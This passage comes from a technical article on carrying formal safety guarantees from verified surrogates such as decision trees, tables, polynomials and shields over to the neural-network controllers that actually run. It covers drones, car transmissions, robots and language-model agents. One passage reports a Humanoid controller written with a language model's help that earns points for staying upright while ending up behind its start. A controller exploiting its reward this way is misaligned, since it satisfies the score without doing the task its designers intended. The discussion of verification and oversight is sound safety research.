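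Another option is to calculate the ranges from the network. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an optimiser to find the lowest and highest probability of each action across all states in a group. The resulting failure probability is a proven upper bound for the network if the model of the environment is correct. This method requires analysing the network but doesn't need a tree.

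Farooq and Iqbal's intervals would cover the trees' 2.1% disagreement rate only if they included the networks' actions and held in every state. If the intervals describe only the trees and the average behaviour of neighbours, transfer to the networks remains as uncertain as before.

### A checklist for assessors

1. Which controller will run, and is the proof about that controller or a surrogate?
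2. Do the fidelity tests use fresh, whole runs of that controller, and what share of runs contain any disagreement?
3. Which parts of the verified model are estimates, and could their errors make the system look safer than it is?
4. Is the disagreement rate, multiplied by the number of decisions in a run (including every agent's), smaller than the slack?
5. What upper limit on failure do the network's own test runs give without the tree?
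6. Did the researchers also run the tree in the simulator, and does the comparison cover every property they say transfers?
7. Are the gaps between tree and network smaller than their statistical intervals?
8. If the model uses ranges of probabilities, do they all hold at once, and in every state they cover?
9. Which starts and conditions did the tests cover, and will the system meet others in use?

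## Ways to get a guarantee for the controller that runs

The drone study's guarantee didn't carry over to the networks because the trees disagreed with them too often. A larger sample would only have made the estimate of the disagreement rate more precise. The methods below don't rely on that rate. An engineer can deploy the tree itself, convert the network into a tree that matches it everywhere, prove safety for every action close to the verified one, verify a learned model of the environment, or check each action before the system carries it out.

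### Deploying the tree as a table

If the verified tree controls the system, the proof applies to it directly. The car industry has another reason to run the tree instead of the network. ISO 26262, the international standard for automotive software, makes no provision for machine learning, so Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, treat a neural network as unusable in a production car. They converted networks into trees and then into look-up tables, which control engineers already use and know how to review.

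Laflamme and colleagues trained networks to choose gears for an automatic transmission in a simulated car, with the aim of saving fuel while following a prescribed speed. The networks received the car's speed, the engine's speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. To collect training data for the trees, the researchers recorded the gear the network chose for each of the million combinations of 100 values per variable. They then fitted trees of limited depth. Sampling the whole state space like this is feasible with three variables but not with many more.

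A tree becomes a table when every threshold cuts the whole range of its variable. With N_i thresholds on variable i, the number of entries is

S = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)(N₃ + 1).

One tree of depth 3 had two thresholds for the car's speed, four for the engine's speed and one for the pedal, so it could be written as a table with 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. On the driving cycle used for training, the table achieved 40.9 miles per gallon, compared with 46.5 for its network and 38.8 for the controller supplied with the simulator. The table kept about 27% of the network's improvement over the supplied controller. It also followed the prescribed speed better, with no faults, while the other two controllers had eight each (the test allows ten).

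Trees reliably matched their networks' fuel economy only at depths of about 9 or more. A tree of depth 9 can have 511 questions, and if these divide evenly among the three variables, its table has about five million entries. The tree is then much smaller, so a verifier should work on the tree.

Reading the 30-entry table revealed one odd entry. At high road speed, with the engine above 3,667 revolutions per minute and the pedal at most half down, it selects fifth gear, while every other entry for that road speed and pedal range selects eighth. The simulated car shifted down this way during a test, and an engineer could correct the entry by hand. But Laflamme and colleagues relied on inspection and simulation rather than proof. Inspection can find a bad entry but is unlikely to find a fault that builds up over many reasonable-looking decisions.

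### Converting the network exactly

A tree that makes the same decision as the network in every state loses no performance. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) builds such a tree from the network's weights, without training data. The network remains the controller, and the tree serves only for verification.

Their method applies to networks of ReLU neurons. Each of these computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. In a region of states where no neuron switches between the two cases, the whole network is a linear function. The conversion finds these regions one question at a time:

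1. Take the first neuron that can be either positive or zero in the current region, and make "is its sum positive?" the next question.
2. On each side of that question, the neuron's output is now a known linear function of the state, so substitute it into the next layer.
3. When no such neuron remains, compare the scores of the actions, and add a question wherever more than one action can win.
4. Create a leaf when the same action wins throughout the region.

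Before adding a question, the algorithm uses linear programs to check that both answers are possible, so it doesn't grow branches that no state can reach.

Chang and colleagues' example has two inputs, one hidden neuron and three actions. The neuron outputs x₁ if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. Actions 1, 2 and 3 score 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output, respectively. The tree first tests whether x₁ is positive. If not, action 1 has the highest score and is selected. If so, the tree tests whether x₁ exceeds 0.001, and selects action 3 if it does and action 1 if it doesn't. These three leaves reproduce the network exactly. In general the tests involve weighted sums of several variables, so the leaves have slanted sides instead of being boxes.

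The tree's size depends mainly on the number of inputs. For a network with d inputs, A actions and hidden layers of widths w₁, w₂ and so on, Chang and colleagues bound the number of nodes by a constant times

2^A · (w₁^d / d!) · (w₂^d / d!) · …

Doubling the width of one hidden layer multiplies this bound by 4 in mountain-car, which has two inputs, and by 16 in cart-pole, which has four. With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, it comes to about 34 million for mountain-car and 2 trillion for cart-pole. Actual trees can be far smaller. Every network in the study, including a mountain-car network of that size, took under a minute to convert.

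Verification was up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for mountain-car over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole over 25 steps. The method enclosed the reachable states in a new box every step or two. When Chang and colleagues instead encoded a whole mountain-car run as one formula, verification took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps for even the one-neuron network, and beyond 64 steps for its three-leaf tree. For cart-pole, verification did not finish within that time for any controller beyond ten steps. Guarantees for an exact copy also hold for the network, but most of the difficulty of verifying a run remains.

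Chang and colleagues also measure the speed-ups against their own solver applied to the network, and leave a fuller comparison with the best network verifiers to future work. The equality between the network and the tree holds for exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding could make them differ in states extremely close to a boundary, so a careful proof should allow for either action there.

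### Training a network that is already simple

Converting a finished network can produce a very large tree, because nothing in ordinary training limits the number of regions. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, presented in 2023, fix the regions before training starts. They divide the state space into a grid, and the network's first layer replaces the state with the limits of its grid cell. The remaining layers therefore receive the same input everywhere in the cell and output the same coefficients, b, c₁, c₂ and so on. The action is then

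a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …,

calculated from the exact state. To extract the rule for a cell, an engineer feeds in any one state from it and reads off the coefficients. In a two-variable example with four cells, the rule in one of them is a = −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂. The result is equivalent to a tree with axis-aligned questions and linear functions in its leaves, like the three-node tree that Bastani and colleagues used to prove stability. Standard reinforcement learning can train it because the grid is hidden inside the network.

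Verification was up to 438 times faster than for ordinary networks, and performance on the tasks was comparable. On a task with 12 state variables, the verifier followed runs for up to seven times as many steps as existing tools could.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 12 variables, cutting each in half gives 4,096 cells, and cutting each into ten gives a trillion. The method also can't verify an existing network trained in the ordinary way. It suits a project that can still choose its architecture, particularly one with continuous actions.

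### Proving safety for every nearby action

With continuous actions, the network doesn't have to match the tree exactly for the guarantee to carry over. A verifier can prove that the system stays safe even if the action differs from the tree's by up to a tolerance η at every step. The proof then applies to any controller that stays within η of the tree in all the states the proof covers, including the network if it meets this condition. This method accounts for the imitation error at each step of the verification, whereas the earlier recursion for continuous actions added it to a finished proof.

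This doesn't help in standard cart-pole, where the only two actions are pushes 20 newtons apart. Any tolerance wide enough to include the wrong push would allow every action.

Control engineers developed the idea for a different kind of teacher, model predictive control. At every step, this method simulates the system ahead, finds the best sequence of actions and carries out the first one. Such a controller can come with a safety proof, but the optimisation may be too slow for the hardware, so engineers train a network to imitate it. Unlike with a decision-tree copy, the proof is for the original and the copy is what runs, but the guarantee still has to carry over from one to the other.

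Hertneck and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, choose the tolerance first:

1. Pick η and design a predictive controller that stays safe even if every action is off by up to η. If no such design exists, reduce η.
2. Train a network to imitate that controller.
3. Simulate runs from random starts and count those that pass the test.
4. If too few pass, train again.

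In the review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a run passes if the network's action stays within η of the original controller's at every step. The share of runs that fail is then ρ, the chance of at least one disagreement, with differences smaller than η ignored. So ρ can be small even when the two controllers never choose exactly the same action.

The guarantee is still statistical. It covers safety and stability from a stated fraction of starting states, at a stated confidence. Hertneck and colleagues calculate the fraction and the confidence with Hoeffding's inequality. If every simulated run passes, their formula requires about 26,500 runs to show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of starting states are safe. The formula for tests without failures requires only 459, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take into account that failures are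 rare.

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) extends the method to a robot arm and divides the tolerance between two kinds of error. The original controller is designed to tolerate a certain total disturbance. The mismatch between the model and the real arm uses up part of this tolerance, and the imitation error must stay within the rest. This paper too tests whole runs, because a guaranteed error limit for every possible input is hard to obtain by supervised learning, especially with deep networks. According to the review, the researchers had difficulty passing the test at high probability levels. The network still worked well in practice and ran 200 times faster than the original controller.

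Bounding the error everywhere, instead of only on sampled runs, requires a limit on how fast it can change between tested states. Suppose the error is at most 0.01 at every point of a grid and changes by at most 10 times the distance moved. The error is then at most 0.05 anywhere within 0.004 of a grid point, so points 0.008 apart cover the whole region. For four variables that each range over 0.1, this takes 13⁴ = 28,561 points. If each variable ranges over 1, it takes 125⁴, or about 244 million. For a tree, the calculation has to treat each leaf separately because the tree's output can jump between leaves.

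Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use Lipschitz bounds of this kind to guarantee safety and stability before deployment. Like Hertneck and colleagues, they treat the imitation error as a disturbance that the original controller must withstand. Their design conditions ensure that the network inherits the guarantees, so it doesn't need separate verification afterwards or a safety filter during operation. In simulation, the network reproduced the original controller's behaviour with less computation.

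*ReachNN* (2019) applies a certified error bound when the network is the original and stays in control. Its surrogate is a polynomial instead of a tree. For a network f with one input between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree n is

B_n(x) = Σ_k f(k/n) · C(n, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^{n−k},

where k runs from 0 to n. It requires the network's output at only n + 1 points. If f changes by at most L times the change in its input, a standard result limits the error to L/(2√n), or Lw/(2√n) on an interval of width w. With L = 2, w = 0.1 and n = 16, the network's action is always within 0.025 of the polynomial's.

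The verifier Flow* then follows the set of reachable states under the polynomial plus or minus this error. Every action of the network lies within that range, so the result covers the network itself without sampling runs. This method again scales poorly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 16 in each variable has 17⁴ = 83,521 coefficients with four variables and about 580 trillion with twelve. *ReachNN* leaves high-dimensional systems and tighter error bounds to future work.

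### Learning a finite model of an unknown environment

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) shows how to learn a finite model and a simplified policy from recorded runs when no dynamics model is available. An encoder maps each real state to one of a limited number of abstract states, and the simplified policy chooses its action based only on the abstract state. A model checker can then calculate the failure probability in the finite model.

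That result is useful only if the model behaves like the real environment. The standard for comparison is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they carry the same labels, such as "unsafe", and if every action leads from them to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Delgrange and colleagues measure the departure from this ideal by the transition loss, L_P. In each state, they compare the true probabilities of the next abstract state with the model's, and they average the difference over the states that the simplified policy visits. For the probability of reaching a failure, the average gap between the environment and the model is then at most

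γ · L_P / (1 − γ).

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and a failure at step t counts as γ^t. The formula sums the model's error over all future steps, giving later steps less weight, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon H in Hε.

To estimate L_P, the researchers run the simplified policy and record the probability that the model assigned to each abstract state that came next. The estimate is the average of one minus that probability. Estimating L_P to within 0.01 at 99.5% confidence takes about 33,400 steps. This figure assumes independent samples, but the steps of a single run are not independent.

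The bound was too loose to use in the published experiments. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023), the cart-pole model has 512 abstract states and an estimated transition loss of 0.40. With γ = 0.99, the calculated failure probability is 3.2%, but the permitted gap is 0.99 × 0.40/0.01, or about 40, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The smallest loss among the five tasks, 0.13 for Lunar Lander, still gives a gap of 13. The loss would have to be about 0.0001 to bring the gap below one percentage point. The 2021 paper describes losses between 0.2 and 0.6 as upper bounds on the difference in values, but its formula multiplies them by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at this discount.

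The true gap may be much smaller, partly because the estimate penalises randomness. If two abstract states are equally likely to come next, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 is exactly right, but its estimated loss is still 0.5. A finer model or a better estimator could therefore tighten the bound considerably.

Two other limits would remain. Discounting gives late failures little weight, since a failure at step 200 counts only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 times as much as an immediate one. The bound is also an average over the states the policy visits in the long run, so it can be much weaker for a start state that the policy rarely visits.

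Both papers state that the guarantee covers only the simplified policy. The encoder, a neural network, has to run with it, and the transition loss already includes the encoder's effect. The original network has no guarantee, even though the simplified policies earned similar rewards. The 2023 version trained the simplified policy up to ten times faster than before.

### Checking each action before it happens

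A network can stay in control without any limit on its disagreement with the tree if something overrides its dangerous actions. This arrangement, called shielding, combines the network f with a verified policy g and a set of safe states φ. The set is an inductive invariant for g, so g never takes the system out of it. Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, define the combined controller as

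h(s) = f(s) if every possible next state under f(s) lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise.

A system that starts in φ never leaves it, whatever action the network proposes and however long it runs. If the action passes the check, the next state is in φ because the check ensures it. If the action fails, g acts instead, and the next state is in φ because φ is invariant under g.

For example, a system might have one variable, x, whose next value is 1.1x plus the action plus an unknown disturbance between −0.05 and 0.05. φ is the set of states from −1 to 1, and the verified policy chooses the action −0.5x. Under that policy, the next state is 0.6x plus the disturbance. From any state in φ, the next state is therefore between −0.65 and 0.65, so φ is an invariant. At x = 0.8, an action of 0 leads to a state between 0.83 and 0.93, so the shield allows it. An action of 0.1 leads to a state between 0.93 and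 1.03, which could be outside φ, so the shield replaces it with the verified policy's action, −0.4, which brings x to about 0.48.

Anderson and colleagues restrict g to simple symbolic forms that a verifier can handle, and a small tree is a natural choice. Some proofs about trees already contain a suitable set. The region V ≤ ρ from the stability proof of Bastani and colleagues is an invariant for their three-node cart-pole tree, but a shield would need a version that bounds the approximation error and accounts for the controller making 50 separate decisions a second. The fixpoint that Schilling and colleagues found is also an invariant, for the pole's angle and angular velocity. But it contains only states that the tree reaches, so a network that balances the pole differently would often trigger the override.

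The size of φ therefore determines how much of the network's performance the shield preserves. Any invariant that contains the start states is enough to prove the tree safe, but a shield needs the largest one available. The shield also needs a dynamics model that covers every possible next state, and enough computing time to apply the model before each action. If the model is wrong, the network's action can pass the check and still take the system out of φ.

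A controller that lets the network act when it agrees with the tree, and follows the tree otherwise, always takes the tree's action, so it is equivalent to running the tree alone. A shield is useful because it checks where an action leads, and allows the network to differ from the tree when the difference is harmless.

### Stopping before a likely deviation

Some systems can stop safely, such as a delivery robot that can halt and call for help. For these, *Learning When to Stop* offers a run-time check that doesn't need a dynamics model. The copy, which could be a tree, controls the system, but the system stops when the copy's training data no longer determine what the expert would do.

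The method starts with all the candidate policies that match every recorded action of the expert. One of them takes control, and a small group of the others serve as validators. The system continues as long as all the validators would choose the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. It stops because the expert is also one of the candidates, so the copy might be wrong in a state where well-chosen candidates disagree.

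To choose validators, the learner also needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the environment where the copy will run, but not the expert's actions there. The method allows that environment's physics to differ from the training environment's in any way, whereas measured fidelity doesn't protect against such differences.

For deterministic policies, the theorem limits how often the copy stops in the training environment and how much more cost it incurs than the expert in the new one before stopping. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the confidence level is 95%. With 58,000 recorded runs from each environment and up to 140 validators, the copy stops in at most about 7% of training runs, and its failure probability before stopping is at most about 28 percentage points above the expert's. Reducing the 28 points to one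 would take about 46 million runs from each environment. These figures are worst-case bounds calculated from the theorem, and practical performance may be much better.

The basic theorem holds only if the expert is among the candidates, which is rare when the candidates are small trees. An extended version drops this assumption, but its guarantee weakens as the best candidate becomes more likely to deviate from the expert during a run.

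Stopping doesn't help in cart-pole, because the pole falls if nobody pushes the cart. The paper therefore also analyses a version for stochastic policies in which the expert takes over. It bounds the cost of the whole run, so that the copy can't leave the expert in a hopeless position. If the expert is an unverified network, this shows only that the combination does about as well as the network. An absolute safety guarantee requires a verified policy to take over and a proof that this policy can recover from the state where the copy stops.

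### Matching the method to the system

| Situation | Method | What the guarantee covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small tree performs well enough, or rules exclude networks | Deploy the tree or its table | The tree, in every state the proof considers | Lost performance |
| An existing ReLU network with few inputs and a short list of actions | Exact conversion | The network itself | A tree that can grow very large |
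| Training has not begun and actions are continuous | A network with one linear rule per grid cell | The network itself | Cells multiply with each variable |
| Continuous actions and a controller that tolerates small errors | Robust design with a limit on imitation error | The copy, for most starts if tested by sampling, or for all starts with a proven limit | Designing for the tolerance, and proving the limit |
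| An existing smooth network with few inputs and known physics | Polynomial surrogate with a certified error | The network itself | Loose bounds with many variables |
| Nobody knows the dynamics | Learned finite model | The simplified policy only, on average over its visits | Bounds too loose to use so far |
| The network performs much better than any verified policy, and the dynamics are known | Shield with a verified fallback | The network and fallback together, for unlimited time | A large safe set, and a check before every action |
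| The system can stop safely, but its surroundings may change | Selective imitation | The copy's extra cost before it stops, compared with the expert | Many recorded runs, and interruptions |

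## Large agents that no small tree is known to copy

Most of the controllers in the proofs so far take only a few numbers as input and choose from a short list of actions. Larger agents raise four obstacles. A tree needs input variables with a clear meaning, and it may need an enormous number of leaves. A proof about whole runs needs a dynamics model, and longer runs leave less room for the tree and the network to disagree. These obstacles can occur separately. Atari Pong has a fairly small tree but no dynamics model. The simulated runner half-cheetah has meaningful variables, but the tree VIPER produces for it is very large.

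### Inputs that mean something

Atari networks usually receive four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Testing the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about where the ball is in Pong, so researchers usually give the tree different inputs. VIPER's Pong tree received positions and velocities, and *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also replaces Atari's pixels with lists of objects. Bastani and colleagues consider such inputs reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs already need a dynamics model written in these variables.

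Someone still has to choose the right variables. In Seaquest, a submarine game that Kohler and colleagues use as an example, no tree can learn to surface when oxygen runs low if the variables leave out the oxygen gauge. In Ms. Pac-Man, an object detector may treat the maze walls as background, although the player needs them to navigate. The drone trees also depended on hand-designed variables, and Farooq and Iqbal found that the distance to the nearest target accounted for 18% of the trees' splits. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) aims to remove this manual work.

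In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a network compresses the Atari frames into 16 numbers, which the tree uses as its variables. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees scored almost exactly the same as two of the three networks they copied. In RoadRunner, they scored 98.9% and 102.7% as much as those two. The third network took the same action at every step in both games, so copying it perfectly was trivial and not a meaningful test.

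But the first split in one of the Ms. Pac-Man trees tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and feature 13 has no known meaning. A requirement such as "never move next to a ghost" can't be written as limits on these 16 numbers, so a verifier has no forbidden region to compare with the tree's boxes. As in Pong, a proof about the tree also wouldn't cover the network that turns the image into features.

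### How large the tree has to be

The half-cheetah controller reads 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and sets six motor torques. VIPER's tree copy of it has 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189. Reading the tree's 4,879 leaves at one minute each would take a person 81 hours. Bastani and colleagues reported no proof about this tree.

Questions about single decisions remain manageable even when a tree is too large for a person to read, because a verifier can check thousands of boxes one at a time. A high reward doesn't show that a tree closely copies the network. On Lunar Lander, Qian and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that earned almost twice its teacher network's reward while choosing the same action in only 73% of states. A tree that matched the network's action in 78% of states earned less than half the network's reward.

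Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, limited their trees to 1,024 leaves. On half-cheetah, their network scored 8,898 and the tree 5,023. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the network scored 3,917 and the tree 1,815. They suspect that the limit on leaves caused these gaps. Kohler and colleagues had reported trees that matched their network on half-cheetah, though not on Walker2d or the one-legged Hopper. Both groups used the same extraction method, so their conflicting results on half-cheetah are hard to explain.

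Fitting algorithms often use all the leaves they are allowed, so a large extracted tree doesn't prove that the task needs one. Ringer and Tokic pruned a cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions, a tree pruned to 117 leaves averaged 149 points, and pruning it further to 32 leaves raised the average to 206. Scores varied widely between runs, so the improvement may be partly luck, but the smaller tree was not clearly worse. For most large agents, we know only that nobody has found a small tree that copies them.

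For some functions, though, no small axis-aligned tree exists. The standard example is parity, where the action depends on whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even. With 20 binary variables, changing any one of them changes the correct action. A leaf can therefore be right for every input that reaches it only if the path to it tests all 20 variables. Such a leaf covers just one combination of values, so an exact tree needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves.

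A network with one hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons can compute the same function. Let s be the number of ones in the input. The neurons output s, s − 1, …, s − 19, with negative values replaced by zero. The network adds these outputs with weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. For s = 3 this gives 3 − 2·2 + 2·1 = 1, which means odd, and for s = 4 it gives 4 − 2·3 + 2·2 − 2·1 = 0, which means even.

An approximate tree does hardly any better than guessing. If the path to a leaf leaves out even one variable, exactly half of the inputs in that leaf are odd. So if all input combinations are equally common, a tree with 1,024 leaves agrees with the network on at most 50.05% of them.

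Parity is an extreme case, and nothing here shows that real controllers compute anything like it. The number of leaves also depends on which tests the tree can use. If it can compare the sum of the inputs with a threshold, 21 leaves are enough. A short program can use a loop to count the ones, which is one reason to extract programs instead of trees.

### Programs written by language models

Two recent projects use language models to write controllers as programs. *Program Distillation* (2026) has a language model write a program, then repeatedly test and revise it. On 27 control tasks, the programs had a normalised mean score of 0.728, higher than the scores of networks trained with PPO and methods that consult a language model during the run. The programs run on an ordinary processor without calling the model again.

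For continuous actions, *Code to Control* (2026) uses a language model to write code that computes useful variables from the state, and an optimiser to find the table of numbers that turns those variables into actions. This method scored higher than two other program-writing methods on nine of ten simulated robot tasks. But its Humanoid controller scored 473 points while typically ending up 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The task gives points at every step for staying upright, so a controller can score well while hardly moving.

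Both results are about performance. As with a directly trained tree, a proof about such a program would apply only to the program, not to the language model that wrote it.

### A model of the environment

Bastani and colleagues had no dynamics model for Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove anything about whole games. They expected this to be less of a problem in robotics, where engineers have models even of complex machines such as the walking robot ATLAS.

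A verifier needs equations or bounds that apply to whole sets of states, so a simulator, which calculates one run at a time, is not enough on its own. For a walking robot, those equations change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground, and the states in one set may make contact at different moments. When they do, the verifier has to split the set by which feet are on the ground as well as by the tree's thresholds.

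Marzari and colleagues list inaccurate models, disturbances and environments that change over time as open problems. They also note that researchers have no standard benchmarks for verifying whole runs. They compare tools on questions about single decisions by reinforcement-learning policies, in small tasks such as cart-pole, Lunar Lander and aircraft collision avoidance.

### Longer runs leave less room for disagreement

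Suppose an agent makes 5,000 decisions in a run and the slack is 1%. The worst-case bound then requires a disagreement rate of at most

0.01/5,000 = 0.000002,

or one disagreement in 500,000 decisions. The drone trees disagreed with their networks 10,500 times as often.

Agents already do work on this scale. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about one hour in March 2025 and now double about every 3.6 months.

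Making 5,000 decisions over 27 hours of human work would mean one every 19 seconds. An agent may need many more decisions or far fewer, because METR measures human time and not the agent's decisions. But if the number of decisions grows in proportion to task length, the permitted disagreement rate halves every 3.6 months.

Counting runs instead of decisions helps if disagreements between the tree and the network cluster in a few runs. But to put a 1% limit on the share of runs with a disagreement, the tree would have to match the network on every decision in 299 runs, or about 1.5 million decisions.

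### Agents that read and write text

Language-model agents face all four obstacles. For a coding agent, the state is the history of the task, including every command and every reply from the computer. This history grows with each turn, but a tree needs a fixed list of variables.

Actions are also hard to compare. A one-character difference between two commands can have no effect, or it can change which files are deleted. Anyone measuring a disagreement rate must first decide which differences count. Many agents also generate text partly at random, so the same model can produce different actions from the same input.

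The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes two further problems for verification. Many existing methods assume that a network's operations are piecewise linear, but transformers, the networks behind language models, contain some that aren't. And when a policy has memory, verification requires knowing which memory states a real history could produce. If the verifier includes impossible ones, it may report failures that can never happen.

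Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, avoid these difficulties by using very small tasks. They describe the current state to a language model in a short prompt, read one action from its answer, and add the states that could follow. They repeat this until they find no new states, and then the model checker Storm calculates the failure probability. The result covers the language model itself, so no surrogate is needed. But the language model has no memory of earlier steps, and they fix its random choices so that the same prompt always gets the same answer.

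Four of the five small models tested on Frozen Lake with 16 cells fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained on the task. The fifth never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because it could reach only four states and any route to the goal passes through at least seven.

These models are weak by current standards, so their scores are poor evidence about today's agents. The number of states is a problem for any model. In a simplified stock market, Gross and colleagues needed 678 seconds to build and check a formal model with 691 states. At that rate, a million states would take 11 days. Even a 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10³⁰ different ten-word messages.

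*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in LLM agents. It reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. One tool can check a workflow of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if engineers have fixed the whole workflow beforehand, and most deployed agents plan as they go.

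### DAgger for language-model agents

DAgger itself extends to language-model agents. In May 2026, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, by Li, Qiang and colleagues, used it to train small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to fix software faults. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Training used 2,338 tasks and the variant of DAgger in which a random draw at every turn decides whether the student or the teacher acts, with the teacher's share shrinking over the rounds. In each round, the student trained on a fresh batch of runs labelled by the teacher.

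The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs where automated tests check each fix. The figures are the share of 466 tasks solved.

| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Distillation on the student's own runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

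Letting the teacher take some turns, as DAgger does, helped early in training. After about 3,000 examples, the smaller student solved 20% of a 100-task subset with DAgger and 13% when it made every decision itself.

The study also found covariate shift. Li and colleagues measured how much the smaller student's word choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With ordinary imitation, the average divergence per token (a word or part of a word) fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

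This improves the student but doesn't verify anything. The student is still a network with billions of parameters, and the study's "verifier" is a set of tests on the finished repair, not a proof about the agent. The student also isn't a close enough copy to carry a guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, a total divergence of 0.0002 over a run ensures that no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between teacher and student. The average divergence of 0.10 on a single token is 500 times that amount. This comparison is an original calculation, and because the inequality gives only an upper limit, the true difference in behaviour could be much smaller.

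### The case for extracting programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose a different role for large networks. A network learns a task, automated tools turn what it has learned into an ordinary program, and the program may run only if it comes with a proof that it meets its specification. People don't have to understand the proof or trust the AI that found it, because a much simpler program can check every step.

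*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. In a cart-pole proof, these parts are the physics, the limits on the pole and cart, and the program that tracks sets of states. The framework doesn't depend on decision trees and would allow any controller that a verifier can handle.

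Some evidence supports the idea on a small scale. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automatically converted small networks with memory into Python programs for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding how a network worked allowed shorter proofs, but small errors with no clear structure added up and weakened the bounds.

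Proofs about programs are also becoming easier to produce. Dantas and colleagues cite a system that completes 86% of the proofs in a benchmark for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. This helps only after someone has extracted a program, and we don't know whether most of what a large model can do has a short program. Parity has one, but nobody has found one for understanding an ordinary email. If the shortest faithful program has billions of parameters, extracting it doesn't make the system simpler.

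### Objections about specifications and world models

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, so its conclusions about the physical world are only as reliable as the match between the two. It also argues that many of the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model. For example, whether a new DNA sequence would be dangerous depends on how it behaves in a human body, which nobody can simulate in enough detail. Even with perfect equations, a simulation would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make.

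The specification can also be wrong, and a proof against a mistranslated requirement looks just as valid as a proof against the right one. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which language models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The translations followed the language's grammar in up to 96.1% of cases, but GPT-4o captured the intended meaning in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model in 34.2%. Newer models may do much better.

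A correct translation can still leave out something important. The Frozen Lake model that never fell into the water met its safety requirement but never reached the goal. The Humanoid controller could likewise satisfy "don't fall over" without moving forward.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. It can be deliberately cautious and give ranges instead of exact values, as long as the actual values fall within them. A specification can cover one kind of harm without defining good behaviour in general. And people can review a short specification and a list of assumptions much more easily than a network's parameters.

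These replies are convincing for systems engineered to be predictable, such as a program that controls access to a database. They are weaker for biology or human behaviour, where a range wide enough to be trustworthy may include disaster whatever the AI does, in which case the verifier would never approve anything. Dickson's objections therefore limit where the method can work more than they refute it, but those limits exclude some of the threats that motivate the proposal.

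### Surrogates for part of an agent

A small tree may still be useful for one part of a large agent's work. Kohler and colleagues extracted trees of up to 64 nodes for the Atari game Tennis, but none matched the network. They then divided the game by which side of the net the player was on and extracted a 32-node tree for each side. A short program that switched between the two trees did better than a single tree of 32 or 64 nodes.

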